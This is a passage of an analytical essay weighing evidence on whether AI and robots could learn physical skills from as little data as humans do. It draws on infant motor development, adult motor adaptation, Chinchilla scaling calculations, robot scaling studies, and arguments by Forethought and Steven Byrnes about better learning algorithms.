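Measurements at home make six active hours a day plausible. Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026), in *Natural Statistics of Infants’ Everyday Motor Experiences*, put motion sensors in infants' leggings and found that those who could walk were upright for about 35% of their waking time. In an eleven-hour waking day, that is just under four hours, including time spent standing still or holding on to something. New walkers in the playroom were moving for a third of the time, so six such hours contain two hours of movement, or about half the upright time measured at home. Over six months, that is roughly 360 hours of walking.

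Infants also practise before their first step. Leyva (2025) filmed ten infants at home for an hour each month and found that they spent about four months cruising, or moving sideways while holding on to furniture, before they walked alone. But these totals don't show how much practice infants need. Their muscles and brains mature during the same months, so some of the improvement might have come with fewer steps.

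When infants start walking, they lose some of what they learned while crawling. According to Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, experienced 12-month-old crawlers can tell a safe slope from a risky one to within two degrees. New walkers of the same age step over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials, and an experimenter has to catch them. When researchers placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up, walked over the edge and fell. Their knowledge of slopes was tied to one way of moving, even though gravity and the slope had not changed. Adolph (2008) argues that infants have to improvise because the ground and their own ways of moving keep changing. Robot engineers face a similar problem when they move a policy from one robot body to another.

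The kind of practice may matter as much as the amount. Infants walk in curves and zigzags, stop often and step in every direction. In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) tuned the walking of one team of simulated football-playing robots on paths that infants had taken, and rival teams on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on infants' paths consistently beat the others over 1,000 matches. Football also demands turns and sudden stops, so the infants' paths may have resembled the test more closely. But in a second tournament, where every team trained on infants' paths, the team with the most varied paths won.

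### Animals that walk on their first day

Hoofed animals walk within hours of birth, with no practice beyond their movements in the womb. If a foal can do this with almost no physical data, learning to walk cannot always require a million steps.

Much of the difference in how soon a foal and a child walk after birth comes from the timing of birth. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset* (Garwicz and colleagues, 2009) compared 24 species of mammal that walk on the ground. When age was counted from conception instead of birth, adult brain mass accounted for 94% of the variance in when each species starts to walk, and a measure of limb anatomy accounted for another 3.8%. Humans start walking at about the age the model predicts for an animal with such a large brain.

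*Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that sheep and elk stay in the womb longer, so more of their brain development happens before birth. They don't develop faster than other mammals of their kind. Genetic evidence in humans also connects walking with early brain growth. In *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, which covers more than 70,000 infants, genes that predispose children to walk later were associated with larger movement areas in the newborn brain.

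Part of the ability to walk seems to be inborn. Chicks can run almost as well as adult birds without learning to, according to *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy*. Francesco Lacquaniti and colleagues suggest that all legged vertebrates may coordinate their leg muscles with similar networks of nerves in the spine, Science News reports in *Two feet or four, software is the same*.

This evidence supports the first premise more than the second. A foal needs very little physical experience of its own because it inherits a prior that suits its legs, which leaves it little to learn. Evolution built that prior through selection among the foal's ancestors, and a robot with wheels or a five-fingered hand has no ancestors to inherit one from.

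Garwicz and colleagues predict only when an animal will take its first steps, not how well it will walk later. Their result suggests that maturation largely determines when a child starts walking, but it does not show how much of the next six months' practice is necessary. The comparison between species does not support the idea that intelligent animals learn to move sooner, since those with larger brains start walking later. This delay may only mean that larger brains take longer to grow.

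### How quickly adults adapt

Adults who already know how to move can adjust to new physical conditions quickly. In a classic experiment, Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, asked eight people to hold the handle of a small robot arm and move a cursor to targets 10 cm away. The robot then began to push on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity:

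sideways force = −10.1 v₁ − 11.2 v₂

forward force = −11.2 v₁ + 11.1 v₂

v₁ and v₂ are the hand's sideways and forward velocities in metres per second, and the forces are in newtons. If the hand moves sideways at 0.4 metres per second, a total force of about 6 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 grams, pushes it back and off course.

At first the force badly distorted the participants' movements, but over 1,000 practice reaches their paths became nearly as straight as before. When the researchers unexpectedly switched the force off, the participants veered the opposite way, which suggests that their brains had learned to predict and cancel the force, and had not just stiffened the arm. They also veered this way in a part of the workspace where they had never felt the force, so they had learned something more general than which force to expect at each practiced position.

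The largest gains can come early. In force-field data reproduced in *Reward Based Motor Adaptation Mediated by Basal Ganglia*, the error jumped to as much as 30 mm when the force began and fell to nearly zero within about 25 reaches. Experiments of this kind typically involve tens to hundreds of trials, according to *Individual Differences in Sensorimotor Adaptation Are Conserved Over Time* (Moore and Cluff, 2021).

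That is fast for a robot, but an ideal learner could do much better. The force rule contains four unknown numbers, and each movement reveals two components of force. A learner that already knew the form of the rule and could measure forces perfectly would need only two movements in different directions. People don't know the form in advance, and their senses are noisy, so the comparison isn't quite fair. It still suggests that a better learner could need fewer movements than people do, which the optimists' case depends on.

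People also adapt faster to a force they have felt before, which psychologists call savings. Moore and Cluff had 28 young adults practise reaching in a force field, then return a day later and again a week after that. The participants had gone back to normal reaching by the end of each session, but they reached better from the start when the force came back. They needed less practice because they retained something from earlier sessions.

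Varied practice can help people adapt to conditions they have never met. Braun, Aertsen and colleagues (2009), in *Motor Task Variation Induces Structural Learning*, had people reach for targets while seeing a cursor in place of their hand. For one group, the computer rotated the cursor's movement by a random angle between −90° and +90° that changed every eight reaches. After 800 reaches, this group learned a fixed rotation of 60° faster than people who had practised without rotation. It also had less trouble switching to −60°, which normally interferes with what people have just learned.

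Braun and colleagues call this structural learning. The participants seem to have learned that the cursor's movement always differed from their own by some rotation, so they only had to find the new angle. To check whether people might simply have remembered earlier rotations near 60°, the researchers had another group practise equally often with 60° rotations in both directions, mixed with random stretching and skewing. This group learned the new rotation more slowly than the group that had seen only rotations.

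These experiments show on a small scale how a learner can use more data up front and then need less for each new task. The structure people learned from the 800 reaches reduced the practice they needed for the next task, but a structure helps only if it matches the new task. *Structure learning in action* describes an experiment in which people wore various distorting lenses while they practised either walking on a treadmill or balancing. Only those who had practised walking then adapted faster to walking around obstacles.

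Adults who teleoperate a robot arm probably benefit in this way. They have used hundreds of tools, vehicles and computer controls, so an unfamiliar arm is a variation on something they know. New walkers have far less to draw on, which may be one reason they handle their new posture so badly.

### How slowly people master a skill

The speed of early learning can be misleading, because people often keep improving for months or years. Jovanovic (1995) describes an 1899 study by William Bryan and Noble Harter in which telegraph operators became four or five times as productive in Morse code after ten months' experience.

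In 1959 the psychologist Edward Crossman published data on people who operated cigar-making machines. The operators were still getting faster after making more than a million cigars. They eventually levelled off near the shortest cycle time the machine allowed, so the limit came partly from the equipment.

Many practice curves roughly follow what psychologists call the power law of practice. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) gives it as:

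T = NP^c

T is the time a person takes to do the task, P is the amount of practice, N is the time on the first attempt, and c is a negative number that determines how fast the person improves. If c is −0.3 (an invented value), halving the time takes about ten times as much practice. Someone who needs 40 seconds on the first attempt reaches 20 seconds after about ten attempts, 10 after about 100, and 5 after about 1,000.

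People can keep improving with practice for a long time, even when a task presents no new objects or physics to understand. In a laboratory task that the psychologist Robert Seibel devised, people see ten lights, some of them on, and press the matching buttons. There are 1,023 combinations, and people kept getting faster along a power curve for more than 75,000 trials.

People can often perform a physical skill passably after a little experience, but they take far longer to become fast and reliable at it. In *Mobile ALOHA*, three minutes with the two-armed robot made students good enough to attempt a task, but would not have prepared them for precision assembly.

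The power law describes how people improve with practice, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of practice for all learners. People get tired and forget, and their nerves and muscles may need many repetitions to make a movement automatic even when they know exactly what to do. A robot can store a working policy at once. But if later practice teaches people small facts about the machine or the material, a robot will have to learn them too. The cigar makers' curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

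### Whether more intelligent people need less practice

The most direct human test of the thesis would compare how much practice people with different intelligence scores need to reach the same level of motor skill. If people with higher scores needed much less practice, that would suggest that general ability helps with physical learning as well as with reasoning.

In the 1950s, Edwin Fleishman and Walter Hempel gave US airmen extended practice on a coordination test in which they moved a stick and pedals to match patterns of lights. Early on, abilities such as spatial reasoning helped explain who did well. As practice continued, these abilities mattered less and motor abilities mattered more.

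Phillip Ackerman developed a theory of this pattern in the 1980s. A beginner has to understand the instructions and work out a strategy, so general intelligence matters most at the start. Perceptual speed matters more as the person learns to respond quickly, and the speed and accuracy of movement matter most once the skill is nearly automatic. Ackerman found that the link between general intelligence and performance weakens with practice when a task stays consistent, but persists when the task keeps presenting new information. Much of this research used computer tasks, so it is less direct evidence about skills such as handling cloth.

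Reasoning seems to play a similar role in motor adaptation experiments. Bond and Taylor (2017), in *Structural Learning in a Visuomotor Adaptation Task Is Explicitly Accessible*, repeated the training with varied cursor rotations and separated deliberate aiming from automatic adjustment. The advantage in learning a new rotation came entirely from deliberate aiming. People could work out that the cursor was going too far left and aim to the right. Moore and Cluff also cite evidence that people who adapt better to such rotations tend to have better spatial working memory.

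People who can describe the problem in a motor task can sometimes solve it in a few trials. Describing it helps less when the skill depends on muscle forces that change many times a second, because people can't easily turn an explanation into the right muscle commands. Moore and Cluff found that people who adapted well to one force field tended to adapt well to another, but this was only weakly related to how well they adapted to a rotated cursor. People may therefore lack a single, general motor learning ability that higher intelligence could improve.

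These studies favour a limited version of the thesis, in which intelligence speeds up the part of learning that involves working out what to do. They are much weaker evidence about a system far more capable than any person, because all the participants had human bodies, similar brains and years of experience with movement. They varied little in some of the things that might matter most, and a narrow range can hide a relationship that would be obvious over a wider one.

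Suppose the correlation between people's intelligence and their speed of motor learning were 0.3 (an invented figure). Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence would then, on average, be 0.6 standard deviations above average in motor learning. Researchers can't reliably extend this trend to an AI system, which has no place on the human distribution and may use the same network for reasoning and movement. The human evidence doesn't rule out a large gain, but it gives little reason to expect one from better reasoning alone.

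### Twenty hours behind the wheel

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training data, the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving models.

How much more experience self-driving systems have had than a teenager depends heavily on the company. At 15 waking hours a day, a 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 88,000 hours. Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, which at 30 miles per hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,800 times as much. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on their own, which at the same speed is about 6.7 million hours, or about 75 times the teenager's total.

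Neither figure measures training data exactly. Companies don't learn equally from every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is also still a beginner, while a driverless car has to handle rare situations safely from its first day in service. Humans still need far less new data to learn to drive, but that could be because they learn more efficiently, because they already know more, or both.

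### Evolution as pretraining

One explanation is that people start with the results of billions of years of evolution. Patel replies that the genome, at three gigabytes, is too small to contain a pretrained brain. Patel adds that only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading AI model take up terabytes.

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each can take one of four values, which requires two bits, so the genome holds six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even if the whole genome described those connections, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 of them. Evolution therefore cannot have set them one by one, as training sets the weights of a neural network.

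The genome is small, but it may still provide an excellent prior. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that it contains rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. A short rule can specify a huge number of connections if they follow a pattern. Zador thinks this inborn structure explains most animal behaviour, more than clever learning methods do, and lets animals learn quickly. Foals can walk soon after birth, which is good evidence that a small genome can hold enough information for walking.

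In the learning theory from the previous section, with an allowed error of 1%, each correct bit of prior knowledge reduced the number of examples guaranteed to be enough by about 69. A million correct bits, about one part in 6,000 of the genome's capacity, would reduce it by 69 million. A real brain doesn't match that model closely, and the model gives only an upper bound on the examples needed, but the genome's small size clearly doesn't make evolution's contribution small.

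Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error or success that a learner tries to improve. This would help explain why infants keep walking despite falling dozens of times a day. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda point out that walking immediately lets infants travel farther, see more and carry things to their parents. An infant who finds these results rewarding will collect a lot of useful data without anyone organising their practice.

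The thesis depends heavily on what evolution supplied. If evolution supplied mostly general rules for learning, which are software, a capable AI researcher might find similar rules without collecting much physical data. This would support Forethought's expectation that better learning algorithms carry over to new domains. If evolution supplied mostly knowledge about human hands and legs, a machine with a different body has to get the equivalent knowledge somewhere else.

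Patel also replies that evolution cannot explain why AI models need so much data for each additional skill even after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. This argument is strong for the expert data that AI companies collect for office work, but weaker for robots, because pretrained models such as GEN-1 already need little robot data for each new task.

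### What the senses supply

Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of language by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading AI model. Including what people take in through their other senses might raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions.

The total depends heavily on how one converts sensation into data. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated, partly from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits per second. At that rate, one eye would deliver about 400 terabytes in 16 years of waking life. Much of this is repetition, since a room looks almost the same from one moment to the next, so a child could learn far less than 400 terabytes from it.

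Patel replies that blind or deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who sign and read may also encounter far fewer than 200 million tokens. Vast amounts of visual or auditory input therefore cannot be what makes people intelligent.

That is a good answer for general intelligence but a poor one for manual skill, because blind and deaf people still feel objects, sense the position of their limbs and notice the results of their own movements. These may be the most important data for learning to handle things. The volunteers in *Flash ALOHA*, for example, worked faster when they could feel contact. Franchak and colleagues cite observations that infants touch objects for about 60% of the day, and blindness doesn't remove that experience.

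A child also chooses much of this data. An infant who drops a spoon can drop it again from another height, while a network trained on recordings can only learn from what someone else did. Sensory experience can be valuable even if most of it is repetitive, because children direct some of it towards whatever still puzzles them.

### Sixteen years before the first lesson

A learner driver already knows how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and how to steer a bicycle. In the 20 hours of driving practice, the learner picks up the particular controls and rules. Those hours are marginal data, added to years of earlier experience, and a fair comparison would give the machine similar experience first.

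Much of people's apparent advantage at new games comes from what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple platform game, then disguised its objects so that players could not recognise ladders, enemies or safe surfaces. The rules stayed the same, but the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. The researchers also tested a learning program on a smaller game. It did about as well when they disguised what the objects meant, because it had never relied on prior knowledge of them.

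Yet prior experience alone may not explain why people need so little driving practice. Nobody has a general learning method that could take recordings of 16 ordinary years, add 20 hours of driving lessons, and produce a driver as good as a teenager. If one existed, car companies could have avoided much of the work of collecting driving data. The lack of such a method is the best reason to think people also have a better way of learning. Defenders of current methods can reply that companies have never had recordings of a whole childhood, including touch, or been able to let a network choose what happened next.

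Robot data already approaches a human lifetime in quantity. GEN-1's half a million hours of recorded interaction is nearly six times the 88,000 waking hours of a 16-year-old. If people handle objects for 60% of their waking lives, as infants do, it is about ten times the teenager's experience of handling things. That gap is much smaller than the thousands in Patel's driving comparison, though the teenager can do a far wider range of physical work. The teenager's remaining advantage may come partly from better learning, and partly from an inherited prior and 16 years of acting on the world with the same body that later learns to drive.

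## Larger models and better learning algorithms

People may learn physical skills from so little new data partly because they have a better way of learning. AI developers could try to match it by making their models larger or by finding a better learning algorithm. Research on language models gives a rough estimate of how much data larger models can save on their own. There is no such estimate for an algorithm that hasn't been invented yet, so that part of the argument depends on how earlier algorithms have performed in new domains.

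### What an infinitely large model would save

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results. It takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they built to test their findings:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is that from too little data. A, B, α and β are constants.

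Suppose a company has a fixed computing budget and has chosen N and D to get the lowest loss. The computing cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1% more parameters costs as much as 1% more data. At the best split both must reduce the loss equally, since otherwise the company could gain by shifting its budget from one to the other. Adding 1% to N cuts the size term by about α per cent, and adding 1% to D cuts the data term by about β per cent, so:

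α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. If the model becomes infinitely large, the size term vanishes, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss returns to its old level. The company can then divide its data by:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This comes to about 8.5 with the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel rounds it to ten on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

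By the same formula, a model ten times larger needs 3.7 times less data, and one a hundred times larger needs 6 times less, so most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a leading model perhaps 5 trillion parameters, so Patel considers whether a larger model might learn as efficiently as a person. A model twenty times larger would need about 4.5 times less data, but Patel puts the human advantage at a factor of thousands to millions, and concludes that people are on a different scaling curve altogether.

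The exact exponents make only a modest difference to the saving. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 240 of the models from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted the data poorly. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. The new estimates, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1.

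The exponents vary between datasets. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) lists three fits by the AI company DeepSeek in which the ratio β/α ranges from 0.82 to 1.37. With β held at 0.3658, those ratios imply savings by a factor of about 5 to 11. A 2020 OpenAI study implies a ratio of 2.70, which raises the factor to about 36. But according to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, later researchers traced most of the disagreement between the OpenAI and DeepMind results to differences in optimiser settings and in how each team counted parameters and computing power.

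The saving depends more on the starting point. Companies often train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because small models are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, describe a practice of using 2,000 tokens per parameter, while the optimum under the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is about 20. Such a model might have a tenth of the ideal number of parameters and ten times the ideal amount of data. Its size term is then much larger than its data term, and making it infinitely large would reduce the data needed by a factor of roughly 160 to 200. That is far more than Patel's factor of ten and far less than a million, though much of it only makes up for choosing an undersized model.

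### Learning more from the same text

The calculation keeps A, B, α and β fixed, but those constants describe one kind of network, trained in one way, that reads each text about once. A different algorithm could have different constants, and small changes in them have large effects. As a hypothetical example, if a new algorithm raised β from 0.28 to 0.40 and left B unchanged, it would need about 250 million tokens to reduce the data term to the level that now takes a trillion, or 4,000 times less data.

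Researchers have started to look for better training recipes by assuming that text is scarce and computing power is unlimited. Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens. When they took the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, the models started to memorise the text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Two old techniques helped a great deal. The researchers used weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength, and they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

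Five such models together did as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times as much text. When the researchers extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models, the figure rose to 5.17. In a separate test, they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage, so the final model doesn't have to be huge.

The saving stayed at about the same multiple from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted exponents for data were nearly identical, at 0.23 to 0.24. In the formula, the new recipe reduced B and left β almost unchanged. This helps a company running out of text, but the returns from adding more data still diminish at about the same rate.

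The same researchers also gave Llama 3.2 3B, an already trained model, extra training in mathematics. Averaging eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, gave a higher average score than one model trained with the original settings on 73 billion. Part of the gain came from better settings. On 4 billion tokens, a smaller batch size and repeated data raised a single model's average score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and averaging eight models raised it to 40.6%.

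The Chinchilla formula fits badly when data is scarce. It implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five model sizes and four amounts of text, and found that larger models gained more from the extra text. The paper's own formula, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size, predicted the results for the largest amount of text with about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's error. Patel's calculation is therefore least reliable for a huge model with little data, which is the case it describes. But the largest model in these experiments had 1.4 billion parameters, so they don't provide a better number for the largest models.

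A learner can also use computing power to learn more from each document. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite each document 32 times, which was equivalent to training on 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting explanations that linked each part of a document to the next was equivalent to 1.80 times as much. The model that wrote the added text had been trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment. The researchers give reasons to think this does not explain the whole gain, but the figures count only savings in new data and leave out the text used to train that model.

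A better algorithm produced a much larger gain in video games. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, its median score on 26 Atari games was slightly above that of human testers. It performed about as well as DQN, DeepMind's 2015 system, with 500 times less data. DQN's designers had not tried to limit the amount of play, so some of the improvement was easy to achieve. Still, the data saving was far larger than the formula allows for an infinitely large language model.

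### What size does for robots

In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's robotics group trained models of about 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on 20,000 hours of recordings that people made of themselves handling objects with portable grippers. After further training on robot data, each model attempted four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in places and with objects it had not seen. The success rates were 61%, 75% and 79%, from the smallest model to the largest.

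The group also varied the amount of data for the middle model. The model succeeded 26% of the time with no gripper recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours, 69% with 10,000 and 75% with 20,000. The researchers concluded that data was the main bottleneck, because adding data reduced the error in predicting movements more than enlarging the model did.

Larger models look more useful when judged by success rate. Roughly doubling the model from 2 to 5 billion parameters added 14 points, and doubling it again to 10 billion added 4. Three doublings of the data, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, added 22 points, or about 7 each. The 5-billion-parameter model also beat the 2-billion-parameter model by 69% to 61% with half as many hours of gripper recordings, 10,000 instead of 20,000. Even larger models may not save as much data, since the second doubling in size helped much less than the first.

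A larger model may also be necessary to benefit from a large dataset. In Generalist's GEN-0 experiments, models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, which the company calls ossification. A 6-billion-parameter model learned more from the data, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned more still. Earlier researchers had seen ossification in language models of about 10 million parameters, and the company suggests that physical skill requires a much larger model than language does.

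The results measure prediction error on an unfamiliar task, not how often a robot succeeded. They also concern how well models use plentiful data rather than how little they need. A 1-billion-parameter model that cannot make full use of 270,000 hours of recordings might still learn as much as a larger one from the first thousand hours.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the thesis. They froze the weights of language models that can process images, ranging from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. They then attached the same untrained network for producing movements to each model and trained only that network on robot demonstrations. Any advantage of the largest model therefore came from what it had already learned or how it represented a scene.

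On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time after ten demonstrations per task, slightly more often than a 2-billion-parameter model did after fifty (85.6%). This is a fivefold reduction in marginal data. The reduction was smaller in simulated kitchens, where the largest model reached 30.7% with 30 demonstrations per task, well below the 43–46% that the smaller models reached with 100.

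The researchers also had a real two-armed robot plug in a charger. It succeeded in nine of ten attempts with the largest model and four of ten with a 2-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came in aligning and inserting the plug, where a sceptic would expect knowledge from text and images to help least. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well, but the result is good reason to doubt that digital knowledge helps only with recognising objects and understanding instructions.

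The gain may come more from better training on digital data than from the number of parameters. The largest model came from a different company than the others and was trained differently. Among the smaller models, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters made little difference in the kitchens, where all of them scored between 22% and 26% with 30 demonstrations. When Yu and colleagues altered the objects and surroundings in the tabletop tasks, one 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.8%, while a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29.3%.

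Nobody has a Chinchilla formula for robot policies. *Physical AI* points out that the formula treats every piece of data as equally informative, while successive moments in a robot recording are so alike that much of a dataset behaves like repeated text. It also counts only the cost of computing, leaving out robots, operators and the time it takes to put objects back. The closest equivalent comes from driving, where a study using 500,000 hours of recordings found that the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Cars collect data as they are driven, so the best balance between model size and data could be quite different for a robot hand.

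### Forethought's argument for a better algorithm

Forethought's case begins with AI systems that do AI research inside a data centre, and does not depend on making today's models larger. Progress in AI software means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, so these systems can keep improving the software without a growing supply of data. In a software intelligence explosion, they would make many years of such progress in about one year.

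That research could produce a method that learns from as little real-world data as a person does, or less. Forethought is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever be that efficient, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. It is more confident about in-context learning, which already needs much less data. A future model might store what it learns on the job as internal states, which could hold more than a list of words. The AI researchers could also generate practice data from a few real examples, or search for a replacement for today's neural networks.

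These methods would come from work on digital tasks, so they would have to transfer to physical ones. The argument requires only the learning algorithm to transfer, not the trained network. Forethought accepts that a network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm that trained it can learn Go from scratch. The human brain is a striking example, since it evolved for life on the savanna but can learn string theory.

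AI companies would also have an advantage over evolution, which never selected brains for modern work. They could develop learning algorithms on some digital tasks, test them on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, and keep only the algorithms that transferred.

The last step is to collect data for each job. A thousand people recording for four months would produce 333 person-years of data. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours, or about eight 40-year careers, compared with the half a million hours used to train GEN-1. Forethought's timetable therefore doesn't require a robot to learn a trade from a few minutes of experience. A robot that needed several times as much experience as a human apprentice would still have enough data, provided that video without touch is sufficient, which Brooks doubts.

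Forethought expects delays. Today's models learned about current AI methods from millions of explanations written by people, but a newly invented method would come with none. As long as AI systems learn inefficiently, they would have to write much of this material themselves. Companies might also refuse to share recordings of their work, though Forethought thinks AI developers could persuade them by paying enough or by promising to use each company's data only for that company.

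### Do learning algorithms carry over?

Forethought's examples show that algorithms often work in new domains, but the thesis also depends on them remaining data-efficient there. An algorithm can work in a new domain and still need a great deal of data.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a single algorithm that worked well for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it used a lot of data. It had the exact rules of each game and could play against itself very quickly, and it played about 44 million games of chess. A robot that made one attempt a minute, day and night, would take about 84 years to make that many.

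The Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is a more worrying precedent because, when first applied to images, it needed more data than networks designed for them. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google used it to classify photographs. When they trained it on about 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than established vision networks of similar size. It overtook them after pretraining on much larger collections, the largest with about 300 million images. The established networks had a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which the Transformer had to learn from examples.

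Engineers had taught language models to control robots by having them predict each movement as a series of tokens, one at a time. In 2025 researchers at Physical Intelligence and two universities reported that this worked poorly for fast, dexterous tasks. The commands came so close together that each was almost the same as the last, so a model could predict well by copying the previous command. Compressing each stretch of movement before dividing it into tokens solved the problem. An automated researcher could probably find such a fix, but only after someone had tried the method on data from fast movements.

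Dreamer is the best precedent for the optimists. Danijar Hafner and colleagues designed the algorithm to learn a model of its surroundings and practise inside it. The third version, DreamerV3, learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including how to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. In 2022 a team that included Hafner ran an earlier version on real robots. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour, with no simulator. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up.

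The algorithm came from work on games and simulated bodies, but it learned efficiently on real hardware. Infants need months to learn to walk, though they have to do it on two legs and in a growing body. The same algorithm taught robot arms to pick up and move objects, using camera images and a simple signal of success. These tasks are much easier than threading a needle or assembling a gearbox, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer to real hardware for basic movement than for precise handling.

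In a 2025 Nature paper, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind also described a learning algorithm discovered by a machine. In reinforcement learning, a rule determines how an agent changes its weights in response to rewards. People normally write this rule, but here a second network supplied it. The researchers adjusted that network until agents learned to score well on 57 Atari games. The resulting rule outperformed leading human-designed methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. When the researchers repeated the search with a more varied set of 103 games and simulated worlds, they found a rule that did even better on other unfamiliar tasks.

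This is close to the procedure that Forethought proposes, and it worked. But the researchers tested the rule in simulated worlds, where experience is easy to generate, and the search used a huge amount of it. Transferring a rule between games is also a smaller change than transferring it from a game to a robot hand that gets dirty and wears out.

Other algorithms have disappointed on robots. In 2018 Rupam Mahmood and colleagues ran four popular reinforcement learning methods on three kinds of robot. The methods could learn, but they were very sensitive to their settings, and the best method on one task was often not the best on another. However, settings that worked on one robot often worked reasonably well on the others.

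In 2021, Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues tested methods that learn from recorded experience. These methods had done well on standard machine-generated datasets, but on recordings of people controlling robot arms, they often did worse than simple imitation. People perform the same task in many different ways, and the earlier tests had not included that variation.

In 2019, OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with the same general algorithm that had mastered the video game Dota 2. The training was extremely inefficient, taking the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, and the hand still solved only 20% of the hardest scrambles.

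These cases make it likely that some algorithms developed for digital work will run on robots, but leave unclear how much data they will need there. Famous examples also overstate how often methods transfer, because people remember AlphaZero and the Transformer, which did, and forget the methods that worked on a single benchmark. The human brain is an imperfect example too, because evolution shaped it to control a body and people later used it for mathematics, whereas an algorithm from a data centre would have to move from abstract tasks to physical control.

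Forethought's plan to test for transfer answers some of this well. If a new algorithm is sample-efficient, testing it on robots takes little time. A company with a hundred robots could give each one an hour with an unfamiliar task and know by the evening whether the algorithm had learned it. Such trials can't quickly show whether a robot will be reliable over months, but they could weed out algorithms that work only on a computer.

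### Byrnes and the brain's algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a much bigger change than another improvement to language models. He thinks the brain uses learning methods that AI researchers have not yet found. He guesses that an AI as capable and as fast as a person could run, and even be trained from scratch, on a single gaming graphics card. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how little data people need.

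He argues, in part, that no existing general algorithm could learn to drive as quickly as a teenager, even after a comparable upbringing. He also points to specific differences, such as people's ability to keep learning throughout life and cortical circuits that look nothing like the layers of a Transformer. If he is right, a calculation based on the Chinchilla formula doesn't show what a brain-like algorithm could do.

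Some critics reply that the human advantage comes mostly from what people already know. When Dubey and colleagues hid the familiar objects in a game, people lost much of their lead. These critics think known methods could come close to human efficiency with enough memory and prior experience similar to a person's. One critic gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero's successor could learn, from about two years of varied real driving, to drive as well as a person. The model would need more than a thousand times as much memory as the computers in today's Teslas, which could explain why no car company has done it.

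Two years is still far more than a teenager's driving practice but far less than the fleets have driven. The forecast is about a system that nobody has built, so it does not refute Byrnes's point about existing algorithms.

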